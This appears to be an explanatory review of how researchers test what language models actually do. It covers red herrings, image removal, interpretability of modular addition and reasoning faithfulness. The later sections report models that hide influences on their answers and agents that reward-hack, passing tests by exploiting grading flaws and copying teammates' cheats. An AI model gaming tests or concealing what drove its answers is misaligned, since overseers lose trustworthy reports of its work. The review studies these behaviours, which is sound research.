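Researchers can also alter a problem by adding information that a good solver should ignore, like Ann's pears. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level economics problems, adding to each a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Each problem had four versions, with or without the red herring and with or without a request to explain the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times.

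The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't noticeably reduce the loss caused by the red herring. Akimitsu also compared models according to whether they reason before answering. The last column of the table shows the loss as a share of the answers that were right without the red herring.

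| Type of model | Without red herring | With red herring | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection", because the losses in points don't differ detectably between types of model. This wording is too strong for the evidence. The results are consistent with models with no reasoning mode losing anywhere from about 3 points less to nearly 9 points more than models that reason by default. Akimitsu also acknowledges that a null result doesn't show that the types are alike.

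The comparison also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of right answers. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their right answers, while models with no reasoning mode lost almost a third. Points can understate the harm to weak models, because a model's score can't fall on a problem it never solves. When Akimitsu excluded the problems each model never solved without the red herring, the average loss rose from 12.6 to 17.1 points.

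When prompts asked models to explain their answers, adding the red herring reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. The share in which the answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 86% to 85%. When the red herring misled models, they usually reasoned incorrectly and then gave the answer that followed from that reasoning.

Akimitsu treats the drop as a way to distinguish recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer. The experiment doesn't establish this, because someone who works out every answer can still be misled by a passage that looks relevant. No economists took the exam, so we don't know how often people would fall for the same passages. The red herrings typically added 37 words to a 226-word problem. The exam had no version with a harmless passage of the same length, so some of the drop could come from the extra text. It also counted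 all wrong answers alike. If Akimitsu had recorded in advance which answer each red herring should lead to, the results could have shown whether models followed it or just became less accurate.

### Removing the image or the question

Researchers can also remove something the task is supposed to require, as Pfungst did when he blocked the horse's view. If the score does not drop, the model could have earned it without what they removed.

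In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions from six image and video tests, removed the pictures, and gave the questions to four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy.

Those percentages include lucky guesses. One of the six tests has yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the score expected from guessing. On a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept 52% of its margin above that. This is lower than 67% but still high for a test of image understanding.

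Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the questions must contain strong clues to their answers. This result doesn't show that the leading models used the same clues, or that the small model, which can't process images, could replace a radiologist.

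*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from a Polish exam for medical specialists that includes a brain scan and five statements, one of which is false. Four of the statements describe the same kind of bleeding and the fifth describes another, so someone with enough medical knowledge could pick out the fifth without seeing the scan.

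Pokrywka and colleagues removed the image, the question or both from test items. Given only the answer options for questions that never had images, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also sorted the image questions by how much the image should matter. Removing the image lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score more on the 140 questions that depended mainly on the image (from 73.6% to 54.3%) than on the other 146 (from 84.3% to 80.8%).

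Doctors taking the exam scored about 70% on both the image questions and the text-only questions, so the image questions weren't harder for people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% on the same image questions and 87% on the text-only ones. Its lower score on the image questions is probably due at least partly to its own difficulty with images.

Two models can have similar scores with images but very different scores without them. *PathoJev* (2026) tested two sizes of a model that answers questions about tissue samples. On one benchmark, the smaller version scored 94.6% with images and the larger one 95.1%. Without images, the smaller version fell to 62.1%, but the larger one still scored 86.2%. The larger version could have got most of its score from the text, although this doesn't prove that it ignored the images when it had them.

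A small drop in accuracy when images are removed can mean that a model can answer most of the questions from the text, or that it could hardly answer them even with the images. *JMed48k* (2026) found both cases in Japanese licensing exams. Commercial models fell only from 77.3% to 68.1% on radiology questions without the scans, because the text was enough to answer most of them. Specialised medical models also fell only slightly on questions about chemical structures, from an already low 25.8% with the images to 18.8% without them.

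Accuracy can also understate the effect. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced medical images with blank ones, accuracy fell by about 25%, while scores for the models' written reasoning fell by 30 to 51%. The models could sometimes find the right answer but not support it with details from the image.

The way a researcher removes an image can change the result. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and told it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses more of the hidden clues when it answers as though it had an image. Test designers who ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image may therefore miss many of them.

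Asadi and colleagues' solution is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. The filter removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three tests and changed the models' ranking on two of them. But it also favours questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On a microscopy test with five options, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, worse than guessing. The filtered scores therefore don't measure how well a model sees, and Asadi and colleagues use them only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

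Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model does when the image is there. Changing the image tests more directly whether the model uses it. Pokrywka and colleagues mention an older benchmark, VQA v2, which pairs each question with two similar images for which the correct answers differ. A model that ignores the images and always answers a question the same way can get at most one of each pair right.

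### What does a drop in accuracy prove?

A drop in accuracy on altered items shows that the alteration mattered, but it may have changed more than the researcher intended, making the item harder, ambiguous or unnatural. Unnatural items can also exaggerate the differences between two networks, which may behave alike on all their usual inputs and differ only on unfamiliar ones. A dispute about letter puzzles shows how a single control can change the conclusion.

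In a letter puzzle, the solver might see "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and have to change "i j k l" in the same way. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter puzzles.

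GPT-3 might have been reciting a familiar alphabet instead of reasoning by analogy. To test this, *Response* (2023) introduced puzzles with a made-up alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r, q. In this alphabet, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", so "t n j r" should become "t n j q". A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would answer "t n j s". Some puzzles also used larger steps between the letters.

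GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on puzzles that combined a shuffled alphabet with larger steps. People still did well on them, so the puzzles made sense. It was reasonable to conclude that the models had relied on the familiar alphabet and couldn't reason by analogy in general.

But taking larger steps through an unfamiliar alphabet also requires counting, which was a known weakness of language models. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 could write and run code to find each letter's position. GPT-4 then solved the puzzles about as well as people did, but it did significantly worse without code. The alphabet and the analogies were the same in both conditions, so the original drop was poor evidence that GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy.

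A control revealed this problem by removing the suspected obstacle for the model itself, as Firestone recommends. The human baseline showed that people could solve the altered puzzles, but it couldn't have revealed the problem, because people find the extra counting along a list easy.

In another control, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models which letter comes just before or after a given letter in each altered alphabet. The models were usually right, so they generally understood the new order, but finding a neighbouring letter doesn't test whether a model can count several places along the list.

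The wrong answers could help show which explanation is right. If a model relies on the ordinary alphabet, many of its mistakes should be answers like "t n j s". If it has trouble counting, its mistakes should more often be letters a place or two away from the right one in the new alphabet. Researchers could write down both predictions before running the test, as Zhang and colleagues did with their decoys.

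## Can looking inside a network settle which strategy it uses?

Altered test items can show which rule a model follows, but two networks that follow the same rule give the same answers to every item. To find out whether they also use the same algorithm, researchers have to look at the computations inside. They have done this most thoroughly for *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, because the task is simple enough to write down the candidate algorithms exactly. Researchers still disagree about whether different networks use different algorithms for this task.

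### Two ways to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition is the same arithmetic on a clock with any number of hours, p. A network that does modular addition receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this with p = 59. In the networks they analysed most closely, training arranged the numbers 0 to 58 around several circles. Each circle has its own *frequency*, k, and the angle between consecutive numbers is w = 360° × k/59.

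The *Clock* algorithm, which other researchers had already described in similar networks, adds the angles of a and b and compares the result with the angle of c:

Clock score = cos(w × (a + b − c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angles then match. But the network stores each angle as a point with two coordinates. Adding angles in this form requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y. A transformer can multiply with its *attention* mechanism, which moves information between parts of the input.

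The *Pizza* algorithm avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. So do 7 and 11 on a clock, and their midpoint lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary artificial neurons compute easily. The name comes from the regions around the lines, which look like slices of pizza. The score is

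Pizza score = |cos(w × (a − b) / 2)| × cos(w × (a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, on a circle with a radius of 1.

### Why Pizza needs several circles

That distance is 1 when a and b are the same number and 0 when they lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The sums are 8 and 10, but the centre is on every line, so all the scores are zero and don't identify the right sum.

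With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. On the circle with a frequency of 17, the numbers 30 and 4 are 177° apart, which cuts every score to about 3% of full strength, so a tiny error could change the answer. On the circles with frequencies of 3 and 44, the same two numbers are much closer together, and the scores are at 53% and 34% of full strength. If the network adds up the scores from all three circles, the right answer, 34, has the highest total by a margin hundreds of times larger than on the first circle alone.

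One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks used these three frequencies. When they removed everything but one circle, the network got 33% of the problems right and failed completely on problems with certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91% right, and the intact network got every problem right. A Clock network reduced to three circles still made no mistakes.

### Telling the two apart

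Because the intact networks answered every problem correctly, Zhong and colleagues looked at the score each network gave the right answer. In Pizza, but not in Clock, this score depends on how far apart a and b are. Their measure, *distance irrelevance*, runs from 0, when the distance explains all the variation in the score, to 1, when it explains none. It was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another.

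They also calculated how a score would change if they slightly moved the point for a, and compared this with the change from moving the point for b. The two changes should be the same in Pizza, where only the midpoint matters, but they generally differ in Clock. The similarity between the changes was 99% for the network they had identified as Pizza and 33% for the one they had identified as Clock. When they reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

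Distance irrelevance uses only the network's output scores. Even when a network is 100% accurate, these scores can therefore give some evidence about its algorithm that the final answers alone do not, without anyone looking inside the network.

The main difference between the networks was that the Pizza network had fixed attention, which treated both inputs alike, while the Clock network could learn where to attend. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the resulting networks shifted from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock. The shift came at a higher share in wider networks, probably because their other layers could do more of the computation. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

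Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about remainders.

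With the exact theorem, we can replace one large clock with several small ones. Suppose we want to add 50 and 51 on a 91-hour clock. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can add them on a 7-hour clock and a 13-hour clock instead. On the 7-hour clock, 50 and 51 become 1 and 2, which add up to 3. On the 13-hour clock, they become 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10. The numbers that land on 3 on the 7-hour clock are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that land on 10 on the 13-hour clock are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

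A clock with 59 hours can't be divided into smaller clocks because 59 is prime, but according to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar to dividing it. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one circle, which narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer fits well on all of them. The theory predicts that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of p, and it did in both Clock and Pizza networks. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with simple waves that fit this account, the networks kept their accuracy under a wide range of training conditions.

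This reply allows for differences in detail. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to programs that carry out the same standard search procedure using different data structures.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the pure Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The researchers concluded this after examining a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, then training hundreds more. If the published Clock network added angles before its layer of neurons, the signals entering those neurons should form a ring. They formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost the same as in the Pizza network.

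Their own results show that some differences remain, though the networks are clearly more alike than the two names suggest. Comparing the effects of moving a and b still separated the two designs fairly well. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also responded to the sum itself, as Clock would require. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the standard network as using Clock.

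### The level of description

Part of this dispute is about what counts as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues described what a network does on each circle, whereas McCracken and colleagues described how the whole network combines its circles. Two networks can handle each circle differently and still combine the results the same way. If we compared individual weights instead, almost any two separately trained networks would count as different.

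The best level of description depends on what we want to predict. The abstract algorithm explains why networks need several circles, and more as p grows. It doesn't predict which sums a network will get wrong if someone removes all but one circle, but the Pizza formula does.

Researchers can also test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two find duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different networks, all at least 96% accurate.

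Their test changes parts of a network that don't affect its answers, then checks whether the altered version resembles the original more closely than another network. A result near 1 means the altered version is about equally close to both, which suggests that the two networks share an algorithm. Networks built from the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. Whether two networks use the same strategy can therefore be a matter of degree.

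The test also worked on language models. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different internal mechanisms to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The test's average result was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

### From reading a feature to changing it

Researchers often start by looking for information they can read from a language model's internal activity. They might find that a simple formula can recover the month mentioned in a question from the activity of a few hundred neurons. This is only a correlation. We can read a car's speed from its speedometer, but moving the needle won't change the speed. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activity that encodes it and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

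In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers found patterns of activity, called *features*, that go with the concept of Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Haiku was working out the answer in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time, so it would be a mistake to assume it used only one strategy.

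A feature that is easy to read can also suggest the wrong algorithm. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama arranges the months in a circle, which suggests that it answers by moving around the circle, much as Clock does. But it could instead add 6 to 8, since August is the eighth month, and convert 14 into February.

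To decide between these explanations, Feucht and colleagues copied part of Llama's internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March, so if Llama had been moving around that circle, the copied activity would have been the same for both. But Llama answered with different numbers for 3 and 15, and when the activity came from a question about six months after August, it answered 14. Llama gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high count as matches, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made it answer "February".

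Llama therefore adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards. It does have the circle, but doesn't use it to add. In the same test, when Llama gave the wrong month, the copied activity still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the result.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. When the researchers switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86%. Groups of these 28 neurons follow the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The cycle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the cycle of 10 gives its last digit. Like the small networks, Llama combines several partial answers, but its cycles suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year.

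Feucht and colleagues also changed Llama's answers about months by altering these cycles, which they had located using only ordinary sums. This is strong evidence that Llama uses the same addition mechanism for both tasks. But they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the original activity, so other things may also help determine the answer.

### Does a model add the way it says it does?

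Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into parts. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that works out its last digit. The last-digit path uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same result.

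When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but they found no sign of it in the computation. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, without using explanations. Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show whether written reasoning is reliable in general.

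The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. It helped Haiku predict the year in a journal citation, where the model had to add the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Haiku uses the feature to calculate the last digit.

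Developers might be able to train models to describe their internal workings more accurately, which is the aim of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Studies of this kind have found that models explain their own internals better than other models do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this isn't evidence of introspection, because a model already works with its own internal format, while another model first has to learn to translate it.

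Researchers don't yet agree on how language models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate mechanisms for separate digits, supported by causal tests. It also describes a rival account in which models place numbers on a spiral and use a version of Clock. Some of these accounts may overlap, because a cycle of 10 and a mechanism for the last digit carry the same information. As of April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified explanation as an open problem.

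### What causal tests can't settle

A causal test can rule out an algorithm, as it did for Llama's circle of months, but more than one algorithm may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with tiny networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler steps can compute it. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is.

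The researchers chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they tried two incompatible algorithms, and both passed the causal tests perfectly. Each algorithm also matched several different sets of neurons. Larger networks have many more possible matches, and researchers can't search them all.

The result also depends on how freely researchers may match the steps of an algorithm to activity in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that with no limits on this matching, a causal test becomes uninformative, because a complicated enough matching can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't use it. The evidence is stronger when the matching is simple and also works on tasks that weren't used to find it, as with Llama's cycles.

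Even a good method reveals only part of a large model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They traced computations in a simplified substitute for Haiku with 30 million features, then checked the main findings on Haiku itself. The substitute doesn't explain how Haiku computes where to direct its attention, and it reproduces the rest imperfectly. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand what the method found even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer.

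These experiments also require access to a model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues could study Haiku because they worked for the company that makes it, but outsiders usually can't repeat such tests on a closed model. Feucht and colleagues could study Llama because Meta publishes its weights. They caution that other models may not add in the same way.

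## Can a model's reasoning text or record of actions show how it got its answer?

Outsiders usually can't look inside the leading models, but they can often read what a model wrote before it answered. When a model uses tools, they can also read a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. These records can reveal a bad method behind a good score. But they don't always show what produced the answer, and the people and models that read them make mistakes.

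*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning *valid* if its steps are correct and fit together, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on internally. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its explanation was valid but not faithful, because the network had added the numbers in another way. A model that never carries might write "7 + 5 is 12, so I put down 2 and forget the 1", which would be faithful but invalid. A reader with enough knowledge can check validity from the text alone, but checking faithfulness requires an experiment.

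### Grading the steps

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right final answer, but 24 of those contained a false step. The overall score was 65% for final answers alone and 55% when the steps also had to be free of errors.

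Most of those errors didn't affect the answer. Eight were in an approach that the model later dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation too small to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One was to a question about whether a quantity in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The AI model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the quantity was a frequency, which happens to fall too. If only these two solutions lose their marks, the score drops from 65% to 64%.

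The gap was larger for an older model, GPT-4o, in a test of medical calculations such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. The original test accepted any final answer within 5% of the right one. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) also required the right formula, the right values from the notes and correct arithmetic, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They replaced the 5% margin with a much stricter one too, so rounding probably accounts for some of the drop.

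In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) gave GPT-5 an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, and it answered 78% of the questions correctly. One reviewer compared its reasoning for 44 of the right answers with the official explanations and gave 42 of them full marks. However, seven of the 44 cited a source that the reviewer couldn't find or that didn't support the claim. GPT-5 can't have got its answer from a source that doesn't exist, so even sound reasoning may come with an unfaithful account of the evidence.

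| Task | Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard physics | Three models from 2026 | 65% | 55% |
| Medical calculations | GPT-4o | 63% | 44% |
| Orthopaedic exam | GPT-5 | 78% | about 75%, estimated from the sample |

The three studies define a sound step differently, so the gaps don't show how the models compare.

Other medical studies grade the stages of a diagnosis. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models and found that all reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But every model failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure, so a list that missed one disease could score the same as a useless one. The two percentages don't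 measure how much worse the models were at the earlier stage.

Grading the reasoning can also distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) broke each model's reasoning into individual facts and compared these with the reasoning in published case reports. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-4 Scout, scored almost the same on diagnosis (0.718 and 0.713 out of 2). Among the open models, Qwen included the largest share of the facts in the case reports, while Llama had the lowest hallucination score.

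### Lucky guesses and reasoning written backwards

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. The labels covered more than whether each step was right or wrong. They included *lucky guess*, a right answer with wrong reasoning, and *post-hoc rationalisation*, reasoning that works backwards from an answer the model has already reached.

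The table compares models trained to reason at length with ordinary models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and MathVista, a test of mathematics questions with pictures. The percentages are shares of all responses.

| Test | Type of model | Accuracy | Lucky guesses | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 51.4% | 6.6% | 40.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Ordinary | 51.5% | 2.7% | 23.2% |
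| MathVista | Reasoning | 77.5% | 11.9% | 35.1% |
| MathVista | Ordinary | 66.6% | 27.0% | 48.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, reasoning models and ordinary models had the same accuracy, but the reasoning models made more than twice as many lucky guesses. On MathVista, the ordinary models guessed more. If the labels are correct, about 40% of the ordinary models' right answers there came with wrong reasoning.

The labels may be unreliable because GPT-4o could see the right answer while labelling, and this seems to have influenced it. Another label was for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. On the text-only tests, GPT-4o gave this label to 85% of right answers and 0.6% of wrong ones, although a model that hesitates before a wrong answer should get it too. Nyandwi and colleagues checked 120 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of the labels, but they checked only six behaviours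 central to their main analysis.

Another problem is that GPT-4o assigned the post-hoc label from the text alone, although the label is a claim about whether the answer or the reasoning came first inside the model.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

Researchers can test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model picks A. They then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

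Suppose researchers add a hint to 100 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 40, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those. The simple faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25%. But models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. If the model would have switched to the same option on 4 of the 40 anyway, the hint caused only 36 of the switches, and the score should be closer to 28%. Researchers can estimate how many switches would have happened anyway by repeating the questions without the hint.

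Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

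These figures don't mean that only a quarter of a model's reasoning is faithful. A hint that gives away the answer can affect the final choice without any reasoning, so the model need not write about it. A long calculation is different, because the model may need to write down intermediate results to use them. MonitorBench, a later test by Wang and colleagues (2026), supports this distinction. As Yeadon and colleagues describe it, a hint that mainly affected the final response was harder to detect in the text than a planted condition that shaped the intermediate steps.

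Even a mention of the hint shows only that the model didn't hide that one influence, and there may have been others.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple formula could predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity before the reasoning began. Changing this activity changed the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer, and sometimes gave true facts from which the answer didn't follow. This is much stronger evidence of post-hoc reasoning than a label based on the text, although it comes from a few selected models and tasks.

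Researchers can also remove something that a model's reasoning text mentions and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that the models often cite concepts that didn't influence their answers. But an answer can also stay the same without a cited concept because the other evidence is enough. A doctor who diagnoses a broken leg from the pain, the swelling and the X-ray would make the same diagnosis without hearing about the swelling, but can still honestly cite it as a reason.

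The 23.3% may also be too high, because some answers would have changed anyway. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models gave their usual answer between 73% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. This instability could help explain why deleting a concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 21%), which the researchers call a paradox. A model's confidence is probably lower when its answer is wrong, so almost any disturbance could change that answer. Asking the question again with nothing deleted, and subtracting those changes, would show how much of the effect comes from the deletion.

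They also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. This is only weak evidence that the models reasoned differently, because when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 13%. Much of the difference may be in the wording.

### What can a passed test hide?

A programming agent is a model that writes and runs code by itself. Evaluators usually count a task as done if the agent's code passes their tests. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, an agent might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or look up a published solution instead of working one out. The score is the same as for an honest solution, but reading the code or the log can reveal the difference.

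METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found many such cases in 2025 among attempts by OpenAI's o3. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, it reports that o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could usually see the code that calculated its score.

An evaluator who finds such attempts can count them as failures. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the evaluator finds from its logs that it cheated on 15 of those 60, its score falls to 45%. The corrected score may understate what the agent can do, since it might have solved some of the 15 honestly. Its real ability on these tasks is between 45% and 60%, and finding out where would require fixing the tests and rerunning the 15.

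Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed this uncertainty by using programming problems that agents could not pass honestly. Each problem came with a test that expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A high pass rate on these problems is therefore a sign of cheating.

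Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments were *preregistered*, meaning that Vaid recorded the predictions and planned analysis in advance. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

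In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not get the sentence, 4 cheated.

The accepted cheat could have influenced agents by showing them how to pass or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same code and changed only its description in the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The cheat's recorded status must therefore have mattered, but most agents still copied the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

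Agents' written reasoning often gave the acceptance as the reason for copying. Vaid treats the label experiments as better evidence because written reasoning can leave out the real cause. In this case, the two kinds of evidence agree.

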